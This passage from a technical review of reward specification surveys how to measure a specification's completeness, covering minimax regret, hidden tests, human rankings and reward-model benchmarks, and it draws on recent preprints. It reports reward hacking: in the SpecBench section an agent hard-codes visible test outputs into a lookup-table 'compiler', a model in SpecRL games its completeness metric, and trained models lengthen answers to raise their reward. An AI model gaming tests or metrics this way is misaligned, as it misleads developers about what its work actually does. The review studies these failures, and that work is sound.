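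Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on small simulated grids with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings. All the robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since a classifier could mistake lava for a target. The method also makes robots avoid good surprises, and the paper gives the example of a giant pot of gold.

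### A feature that no candidate contains

All these limits depend on R* being in the candidate set, or close to something in it. Suppose careful driving takes the delivery robot past a hospital ward, where its noise does harm worth 20, and no candidate has a term for noise. Once the designer says that w is above 0.6, the maximum regret of careful driving across the candidates is zero. But if w is 5, careful driving is actually worth 2.4 + 5 − 20 = −12.6, and its regret is 15.6. Further questions about w would not reveal the harm from noise.

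More generally, write R* = R + U, where R is a candidate and U is everything the candidates leave out. Then

actual regret of π ≤ maximum regret(π) + (max J_U − J_U(π))

where J_U is expected return under U. The last term is the amount by which π falls short of the best possible result on the omitted part. Minimax regret gives no information about this term, so a designer needs some other reason to think it is small.

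A candidate reward function can account for something the designer never named. The robot with raw sensor readings had no lava feature, but some weightings of its readings penalised lava anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this would probably fail if the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, because a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to represent the true reward. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also needs a prior over possible true rewards.

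Disagreement between candidates isn't a reliable warning either. The preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to rewards when value estimates or human annotators disagree. The method explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of this disagreement. But if everyone overlooks the noise, they can agree closely and still be wrong by 20. The preprint reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents, but its annotators were synthetic, so the result doesn't show that the assumption holds for people.

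### Does a larger set help?

A designer who suspects that something is missing can add candidates. Suppose the designer now allows for noise as a side effect of careful driving, with a penalty anywhere from 0 to 20. With w above 0.6, careful driving has a maximum regret of 20, and fast driving has a maximum regret of 9.4. If the robot has to choose one outright, it now drives fast, which is right if the penalty is 20. If the penalty is 0, the robot could lose up to 9.4. Adding the candidates has replaced a hidden error with a question the designer can answer, namely whether the noise matters.

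Lutz and colleagues note that adding candidates can never lower minimax regret. A specification can therefore look more complete because its designer considered fewer candidates. A regret figure means little unless the designer also reports the candidate set used to compute it.

At the other extreme, a set can be too large to be useful. Suppose the delivery robot must choose among 1,000 spots, and the set contains every reward that gives each spot a value between 0 and 1. Picking a spot at random gives the best guarantee, but the maximum regret is still 0.999.

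Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, test sets between these extremes. Their candidates are all the rewards that have a given correlation r with the written reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. Let S be the new policy's average written reward, scaled so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If R* is in the set, they prove that

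improvement over the reference policy ≥ rS − √(1 − r²) × D

where the improvement is in standard deviations of true reward. D measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's, beyond what the gain in written reward accounts for. If r is 0.9, the formula guarantees an improvement once S exceeds about 0.48D. If r is 0.3, S must exceed about 3.2D. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values.

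The guarantee covers only policies that stay in states the reference policy visits. In other states, the correlation does not constrain the candidates, so the worst one can be arbitrarily bad. The paper's worst-case results exclude runs that entered such states, although it reports how often policies did so.

A version meant to be less pessimistic limits the set to weighted sums of known features. It did best when the worst case was limited to the same features. Adding features of the true reward that were absent from training lowered its performance but barely affected the version with the broader set. These tests support using broader sets when the feature list may be incomplete, though they measured worst-case value, not regret.

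### Repairing a reward from comparisons

People who compare actual runs may react to harms that nobody listed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such comparisons to correct a written reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks a judge to compare the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, and fits a correction to the reward for each transition. It then repeats these steps with the corrected reward.

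Many corrections could explain the same comparisons, so the method initially favours small, targeted ones. It penalises changes to runs that the original reward ranked correctly. Where the original ranking was wrong, it penalises raising the better run's reward more than lowering the worse run's. These penalties fade over time in case the assumptions behind them are false.

The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and a tomato-watering game, with three random seeds each. The original reward for pandemic response omitted the political damage from lockdowns. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or outperformed every alternative in all four tasks. However, the simulated judge used the true reward, so it already accounted for the missing feature. A human judge might overlook it, and a correction can penalise a harm only if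 the recorded states reflect it.

The paper proves a regret bound for a variant that tracks which policies could still be optimal and can select those that differ most for comparison. Over T rounds, total regret grows roughly as √T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound assumes that returns are a weighted sum of known features, which again excludes cases where returns depend on a feature nobody listed.

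Tracking these policies was intractable, so the version in the experiments does not do it, and the bound does not apply to that version. Under assumptions that include error-free judgements, it has a weaker guarantee that once its policy stops changing, the policy does at least as well as the reference policy. This does not limit regret, since the reference policy may be poor. In the insulin task, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse.

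## What can be measured with tests or human judgements standing in for the intended objective?

Measuring how faithful a specification is to the intended objective, R*, requires some access to R*. A stand-in is evidence that researchers use in place of R*, which gives them part of that access without having to write R* down. Researchers have used hidden tests, outputs known to be wrong, the full version of a shortened task, and a person's ranking of behaviours.

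If the tests or judgements miss the same things as the specification, they won't reveal those gaps, and the specification will look more complete than it is. If they require things the author doesn't care about, the specification will look less complete than it is.

### Hidden tests

When AI agents write more code than anyone can review, developers tend to rely on a test suite to check whether it works, and the suite becomes the agents' specified reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026 preprint) measured how far such a suite can overstate what an agent has achieved.

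Their 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Each task has a written description, tests that the agent can see and run, and hidden tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time. In the database task, for example, they check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The description already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both suites. The measurement is

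gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. The mean gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it did not reach zero even for the strongest models. Any theory linking gaming to capability has to explain this trend. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tried. Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

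The results for three C compilers show how to interpret the gap. The first is an agent's genuine but unfinished attempt. The second comes from later in the same run, when the agent fed the visible test programs to an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. The search procedure selected this version because its visible score was higher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the third under human supervision, working against a different test suite.

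| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Human-supervised | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The gap ranks the unfinished attempt ahead of the human-supervised compiler, which passes almost twice as many hidden tests. A program that didn't work at all would have a gap of zero. Because the reference program passes every hidden test, regret as judged by those tests is

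100% − hidden score = (100% − visible score) + gap

The gap is therefore close to regret only when the visible score is close to 100 percent. It depends on the program as well as the tests, since gaps range from 10 to 97 points on the same visible suite.

Hidden tests can also miss failures. Almost all the human-supervised compiler's failures were on 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs, which it accepted instead of rejecting. It passed over 97 percent of the tests that combine features in valid programs, so without those 61 tests its gap would probably have been around one point. When neither suite checks some use of a program, the gap is too small and the visible suite looks more complete than it is. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct.

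The gap between visible and hidden test results probably overstates gaming, however. In the database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written a separate handler for each feature and the handlers could not share information. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. A developer checking whether the visible tests are adequate doesn't need to know if the fault was deliberate, since the tests missed it either way.

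Adding tests did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, rose by 25 points in the C compiler task, and barely changed in several others. They suggest that richer tests help when the agent could have written the better program but had no incentive to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to implement. The size of the gap therefore reflects the agent's ability as well as what the tests leave out.

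### Wrong outputs that a specification should reject

*SpecRL*, the preprint on formal specifications of programs, uses a program's behaviour as the stand-in for the intended objective. In its terms, a specification is sound if it permits everything the program does, and complete if it permits nothing else. A verifier can prove soundness. To estimate completeness, the method runs the program on several inputs, replaces each output with wrong ones, and reports the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

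Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A specification is scored by the fraction of wrong test outputs it rejects. These are 14, 100 and 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and 99 for the empty list. A weak specification requires only that, for non-empty lists, the result is at least as large as every number in the list. It rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. Adding the requirement that the result be in the list, again for non-empty lists, raises the score to 3/4, because the specification still permits 99 for the empty list.

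These scores depend on the choice of wrong outputs. If the test also included ten outputs below 5 for the same list, the weak specification would reject all of them and score 11/14, or 79 percent, without having improved. *SpecRL* looks for wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, which makes the score stricter but more useful for finding faults. With about 12 wrong outputs per program, some faults will still go undetected.

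The method can find faults that another stand-in misses. One program in the preprint reports whether an item is in a list. The specification supplied with the dataset requires only that a report of "true" be correct, and it rejects two of eight wrong results. An alternative training scheme gave full credit to any specification provably at least as strong as the supplied one, including one that rejected only five of the eight and missed the cases where the item was present but not first.

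*SpecRL* also used the completeness score as a training reward. A language model received up to 0.20 for code that compiled. If the verifier accepted the specification, the model received another 0.30, plus up to 0.50 in proportion to the wrong results the specification rejected. To test the parts of this reward, the researchers retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in separate runs that each left out one part. The table gives averages for a single attempt (pass@1).

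| Training | Completeness score | Specifications verified |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Full reward | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| No reward for rejecting wrong results | 19.1% | below 4.4% |
| No verification requirement | 29.4% | below 1.7% |

Removing the reward for completeness lowered the score by 14.1 percent in relative terms. Removing the verification requirement raised it by 32.3 percent, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning began. The model had found ways to reject wrong results without writing usable specifications, a form of specification gaming that exploited the completeness metric.

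The score is vulnerable because a specification that permits no output gets 100 percent by rejecting every wrong result, even though it also rejects every right one. Requiring verification closes this loophole because the program must satisfy its own specification. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the extra score came from false specifications, since verification also fails when a specification is true but the model has not supplied enough of the proof. If, as the experiment implies, the full method's average includes specifications that fail verification, then at most 4.4 of its 22.2 points can come from specifications that passed.

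The program is also an imperfect stand-in for what its author wants. If it has a bug, a specification must include the bug to get full marks, so a high score can overstate how well the specification captures the author's intention. The score can also be too low when the author would accept several answers. For example, if a search may return any matching item but the program always returns the first, this method can count the other matches as wrong. A specification that permits them all then loses marks for leaving open something that does not matter, like the choice of channel in the boat race.

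### Removing part of a complete task

For written tasks, researchers can start with a description that agents are able to follow, remove part of it and measure how much worse the agents do. The full description and its grader then stand in for R*. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a February preprint, automated this:

1. A language model divides the description into segments that state a goal, constraint, input or piece of context. It estimates how critical each one is and how easily an agent could guess it.
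2. The model deletes one or two segments. It can also replace them with vague wording such as "the file".
3. Agents attempt each version several times. The missing information is outcome-critical if they never succeed, divergent if they succeed only sometimes, and benign if they always succeed.

Some deletions create a different task instead of an incomplete one. For example, cutting the age range from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. Pu and colleagues filter out such cases. In the rest, agents can question a simulated user, a language model that has the original description and answers only about what is missing.

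The benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks from three sources. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Source of tasks | Full description | Part removed | Part removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 88% | 69% | 91% |

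How much an agent's score recovers when it can ask questions depends on whether it asks them. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of its code-repair runs and gained 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and gained nothing, though it started from a higher score of 79 percent.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, an October preprint, separated finishing the task from obeying its constraints, such as a ban on reading certain files. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each either vague or missing. Every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents could ask questions but received no replies. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what replies would have achieved:

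estimated success = (1 − C)J + CF

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question, J is 1 if the run succeeded, and both are 0 otherwise. F is the same system's success rate with the full description. A run succeeds if it finishes the task and obeys the constraints.

| Description | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
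| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The result for missing constraints depends on the grader. Agents finished slightly more often without the constraints than with the full description, so removing the constraints would seem harmless if the grader checked only completion. When the grader also checks the constraints, no agent succeeds. Letting agents ask questions would help little, because they rarely ask about a restriction they have no reason to suspect.

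Vague wording can also be worse than leaving the information out. Without replies to their questions, agents did better with a vague goal than with none, but the estimates reverse this order when agents receive replies, because those with no goal gained far more from asking. Pu and colleagues found that vague references often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion may prompt a question. A method that gives a vague clause partial credit for completeness would not predict this.

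The main omission is whatever the original description already lacked. Researchers can remove only what someone wrote down, and a grader built from the same description probably has the same gaps. The full version is therefore assumed to be complete, which makes every score too high as a measure of completeness relative to R*. The choice of environment can instead lower the scores. Huang and colleagues gave agents distracting tools and, in some cases, tools that the constraints prohibited, so a missing constraint probably did more damage than it would in an ordinary workplace.

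Estimates of how much missing information an agent can recover by asking questions are also likely to be too high. The formula in *AM-BENCH* assumes that any relevant question restores the full description, even if the agent asked about only one point. The simulated user in *LHAW* answers more narrowly but always knows the answer, whereas a real user may have left something out because they had not decided what they wanted.

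### Human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned people's comparisons of behaviours into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, the reward ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the compared runs have the same starting conditions.

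In one of their examples, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash is then worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. All six pairs would match if the crash value were below −90. Without the gamble, σ would be 1 for any negative crash value.

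Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners picked rewards for a small grid game in which an agent must keep itself fed but cannot eat while thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 percent when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. The differences were statistically significant, but a study of 11 people and one simple game is a narrow basis for a general claim.

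The ranking that participants received also came from the researchers, not from a human expert. The researchers ranked 12 runs by the game's own performance measure, which is the time the agent spent not hungry, and used the same measure to judge the trained agents. The results are therefore evidence that people can use the coefficient when the ranking is free of errors, but they don't show how well a real person's ranking stands in for R*.

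The coefficient depends heavily on which runs the person ranks. In the earlier parcel example, the overvalued bin led to maximum regret, yet the coefficient would still be 0.99 if someone ranked all 1,000 spots correctly. If they ranked 12 spots chosen at random, almost 99 percent of samples would not include the bin, and in those samples the coefficient would be 1 whenever it could be calculated. If the 12 were instead the desk, the bin and five spots from each of the other two kinds, the coefficient would be 0.52.

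Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of runs, and they used runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their game, coefficients from 12 such runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. Including runs from an agent trained on the reward under test seems especially important, since that agent is the most likely to find that reward's mistakes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* computes the coefficient on 500 runs, all from training on the known true reward. An agent learning from the true reward has no incentive to seek out the learned reward's mistakes, so the coefficient could be too high.

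Human error can bias the coefficient in either direction. If the person overlooks a harm that the reward also omits, perhaps because the video doesn't show it, the coefficient is too high. Careless mistakes by the person usually lower the coefficient of a faithful reward. Using the coefficient as a training target adds another risk. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them. A learner that optimised it on a fixed set of comparisons could fit those comparisons but get other runs wrong, much as the model in *SpecRL* learned to reject its wrong outputs.

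### Comparing scores across tasks

Although all these scores have a fixed range, they are hard to compare across specifications for different tasks because the unit changes with the stand-in. In *SpecBench*, a single hidden test is worth about nine points in the database task, which has 11, but a third of a point in the C compiler task, which has 299. Even if two tasks had the same number of tests, a failed test might mean a rare inconvenience in one and lost data in the other.

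Stand-ins also vary in difficulty. The largest *SpecRL* model verified more of its specifications on one benchmark than on another (26.4 against 10.4 percent), but its completeness score there was lower (16.5 against 24.3 percent). Differences between the programs may explain part of this, and so may differences in how hard the wrong outputs were to reject. In *LHAW*, the selection of tasks affects the size of the losses. Half the tool-use tasks are outcome-critical by design, compared with 31 percent of the code-repair tasks, so GPT-5.2's larger loss on tool use does not show that descriptions of tool-use tasks are more fragile.

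The categories of missing information are not comparable between *LHAW* and *AM-BENCH* either. *LHAW* uses "constraint" for things like thresholds and filters that determine the answer, whereas *AM-BENCH* uses it for limits on what the agent may do. GPT-5.2 still succeeded on 33 percent of the *LHAW* tool-use tasks that lacked a constraint, while no run in *AM-BENCH* succeeded when the constraints were missing.

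Even the ranking of systems can change from task to task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports alignment coefficients for several reward-learning methods in simulated robot tasks. PEBBLE scored 0.88 on running but 0.35 on standing, while the paper's own method scored 0.60 and 0.63. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, reprinted with *SpecBench*, measured how often agents improved a public score without improving a private one. Of three models, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate when optimising GPU code (70.5 percent) but the highest on a set of algorithm problems (55.7 percent), although the margins of error on the algorithm problems were wide.

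Comparisons are safer within one task, with the stand-in, the system and its search budget fixed. A developer can then check whether a new clause or test reduces the shortfall, as it did for the database, and count how many tasks improve rather than average their scores. To say that one task's specification is more complete than another's, the developer would also need to know how often each failure would occur in use and how much it would matter to the specification's author.

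## Do the candidate metrics rank specifications in the same order?

The candidate metrics can rank two specifications in different orders of completeness, even for a task with four features and four possible policies. Their rankings also differ on real systems, where a reward model's score on a standard benchmark can poorly predict the quality of the language model trained with that reward model.

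### Two rewards for a cleaning robot

Suppose a robot cleans a room that contains a vase. Its owner's intended objective is

R* = clean + tidy + quiet + 5 × vase

The first three features range from 0 to 1, and the vase feature is 1 if the vase stays intact and 0 if it breaks. Specification A is clean + tidy + quiet, and specification B is clean + 5 × vase. The numbers in the next two tables are calculated from this invented example.

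| Policy | Clean | Tidy | Quiet | Vase | R* | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Reckless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A robot that optimises A is reckless and breaks the vase, which gives a regret of 4.4. A robot that optimises B makes a lot of noise and leaves clutter, but its regret is 1.2. The next table gives scores for both specifications on eight metrics, first for this robot and then for a weaker one that cannot carry out the reckless policy. Lower is better in the last two rows.

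| Metric | A | B | A, weaker robot | B, weaker robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features named | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Outcomes valued correctly, up to a constant | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Bits about R* | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Share of importance named | 38% | 75% | 38% | 75% |
| Cosine of the weights | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of policies ranked correctly | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
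| STARC distance | 1.74 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Regret | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

For the stronger robot, A scores better than B on the first three metrics and worse on the other five. A does well on the second row because R* exceeds it by 5 whenever the vase is intact, and a constant difference doesn't affect the robot's choice. But the robot chooses the only outcome that A gets wrong. To count bits, we assume that each weight has eight equally likely values, so a specification conveys three bits for each feature it names with the correct weight.

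The weaker robot behaves perfectly under A, because every policy it can carry out leaves the vase intact. Regret, the STARC distance and the ranking of pairs switch to ranking A higher, while the share of importance and the cosine still rank B higher. Any metric that doesn't depend on what the robot can do ranks A and B the same way for both robots, so it disagrees with regret for one of them.

The feature count can also change while the robot stays the same. If an analyst splits "tidy" into ten features, A names 12 of 13 and B names 2. If the analyst instead splits the condition of the vase into ten features, A names 3 of 13 and B names 11. The number of bits also changes if each new feature gets its own unknown weight, but not if the ten parts of "tidy" must share one weight, because the uncertainty about R* is unchanged.

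### Accuracy and speed of learning

Reward models for language models let us test this on real systems. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that training a language model on every candidate reward model would be prohibitively expensive. Developers therefore usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. This measure resembles the share of pairs ranked correctly in the robot example.

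In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better language models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying how many of the training comparisons used answers from Pythia-2.8B, the small language model they planned to train. They also built a sixth, which ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them only slightly different scores. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on each reward and measured the gain in true reward.

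The perfectly accurate reward model led to much slower improvement than less accurate ones. The table gives each property's correlation with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a standard set of answers | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Variance of scores on the language model's own answers | 0.83 |
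| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

Variance matters because the training method samples answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the likely answers get nearly the same score, each step changes the language model very little. Razin and colleagues proved that, with other factors fixed, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

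The negative correlations for accuracy partly reflect the choice of reward models, since the researchers built one of the six to be accurate but slow to raise true reward. They note that the relationship can vary with the models considered. The result also concerns how fast true reward rises, not the eventual optimum. A perfectly accurate reward model gives its highest score to the best answer, so its regret at the optimum is zero. With a less accurate one, true reward rises faster at first but levels off sooner and may then fall. Even training on ArmoRM, which was R* by construction, raised true reward more slowly at first than training on one of its imperfect copies. When training is short, a complete specification can therefore yield less true reward than an incomplete one, much as rewarding only Ascension would fail in NetHack.

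In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models so, as with the two cleaning robots, no single ranking of the specifications could be right for every system.

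### Choosing answers and training models

Benchmark accuracy seems to predict results better when the reward model only selects among finished answers, as in best-of-n selection, than when it is used for training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each as the true reward for the other nine. RewardBench accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and at 0.64 with the results of training by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. The ten models differed mainly in label noise, so accuracy may predict less well when reward models come from different developers.

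*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, preprint) found a larger difference between the two uses. In most of its categories, the benchmark asks a reward model to pick the one correct answer from four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model chose among 16 answers. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for PPO training. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model started from different models, even if the reward model had a top score. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

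The difference arises partly because best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, while training changes which answers the model gives and can lead it to answers unlike those in the benchmark. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection.

The evidence is mixed on whether to test reward models on answers from the language model they will train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on standard answers but low accuracy on the language model's own answers trained it poorly. But when Wen and colleagues took all their test answers from the model being trained, the rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the test answers mattered more than their source. Comparisons between the best and middling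 answers predicted PPO results better, while comparisons between middling and poor answers predicted best-of-n results better. This fits the earlier finding that state coverage depends on how hard a system optimises.

### When equal scores hide a collapse

The preprint *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each one to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

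Lai and colleagues trace this to reward models making correct choices for the wrong reasons. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but cite the reply's bullet points as the reason. A language model trained on such judgements may learn to add bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. They therefore proposed a fidelity score, which counts a correct choice only if the reasons match a reference explanation. Across the benchmarks, the score's correlation with the trained models' performance was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

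Much of that gap comes from the collapsed run. Recalculating the correlations from the preprint's figures for the other six trained models gives 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide among the successful runs but did not identify the failed one, which a designer most needs to detect. Six or seven models is also a small sample, and some were trained to do well on fidelity. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the score partly measures agreement with Gemini.

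*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, similarly found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict training results better than average scores do. This would be expected if optimisation exploits a reward model's worst errors.

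### Accuracy depends on the test

Two benchmarks that both report accuracy can measure very different things. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored 14 reward models for mathematics with 16 benchmark designs and compared each design with a measure of overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is how far a reward model's scores depart from the true results as it selects from more and more answers.

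The designs explained between about 1% and 94% of the variation in overoptimisation (r²). The weakest design compared correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by a version of GPT-4. The wrong solutions were usually longer, so a reward model could do well by preferring shorter answers. The strongest design compared three correct answers with three wrong ones, all taken from a range of models.

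The benchmark design that best predicts overoptimisation may not best predict the results of training. One design had an r² of about 0.9 with overoptimisation but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues recommend using overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

How well a benchmark appears to predict results also depends on the statistic used. The preprint *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the ranking after PPO training, but the agreement was 0.93 on NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The benchmark did better than two alternatives on both measures.

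Rankings can still help designers write rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, practitioners who saw the coefficient while tuning a reward by hand wrote rewards that produced more successful policies. They still went through 40 iterations of their designs.

### Properties a metric might need

Muslimani and colleagues compared five ways of evaluating rewards, including EPIC and their own coefficient, on properties such as whether potential-based shaping changes the result and whether the method requires a true reward. None had every property. The two that did not need a true reward required human preferences instead.

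The disagreements above suggest several properties a designer might want in a metric, some of which conflict. The metric would be unaffected by splitting features, give equivalent rewards the same score, never fall after a correct addition to the specification, be tied to regret, and be computable without full knowledge of R*.

Suppose the cleaning robot has only two policies, scored on cleanliness, tidiness, quiet and keeping the vase intact. It can work quietly but leave clutter, scoring (1, 0, 1, 1), or tidy up noisily, scoring (0.9, 0.5, 0, 1). Their true returns are 7 and 6.4. A reward for cleanliness alone selects the quiet policy, so its regret is zero. Adding tidiness with its correct weight makes the specified returns 1 and 1.4, so the robot switches to the noisy policy and regret rises to 0.6. A completeness metric that tracks regret therefore falls after this correct addition,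 while the feature count and the number of bits both rise.

The second property conflicts with predicting the results of short training. A shaping bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but designers add one because it can speed up learning. A metric that gives the shaped and unshaped rewards the same score cannot predict which will produce the better policy after a day of training.

Regret also conflicts with the last property, as the two-author argument shows.

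| Metric | Unaffected by splitting | Same score for equivalent rewards | Never lowered by a correct addition | Tied to regret | Computable without full R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage | no | no | yes | no | yes, from a list of features |
| Share of importance named | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cosine of the weights | no | for changes of scale | if the other weights are right | in special cases | no |
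| State coverage | yes | no | no | with the right weighting and a limit on errors | no |
| Mutual information | yes, for a fixed prior | no | yes | no | yes, from a prior |
| STARC distance | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Regret at the optimum | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | yes | except for changes of scale | yes | as an upper limit | yes, if R* is among the candidates |
| Benchmark accuracy | yes | yes | no | weakly | yes |

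Feature coverage and mutual information fail the second test because a shaping bonus can raise either one without changing how the reward ranks policies.

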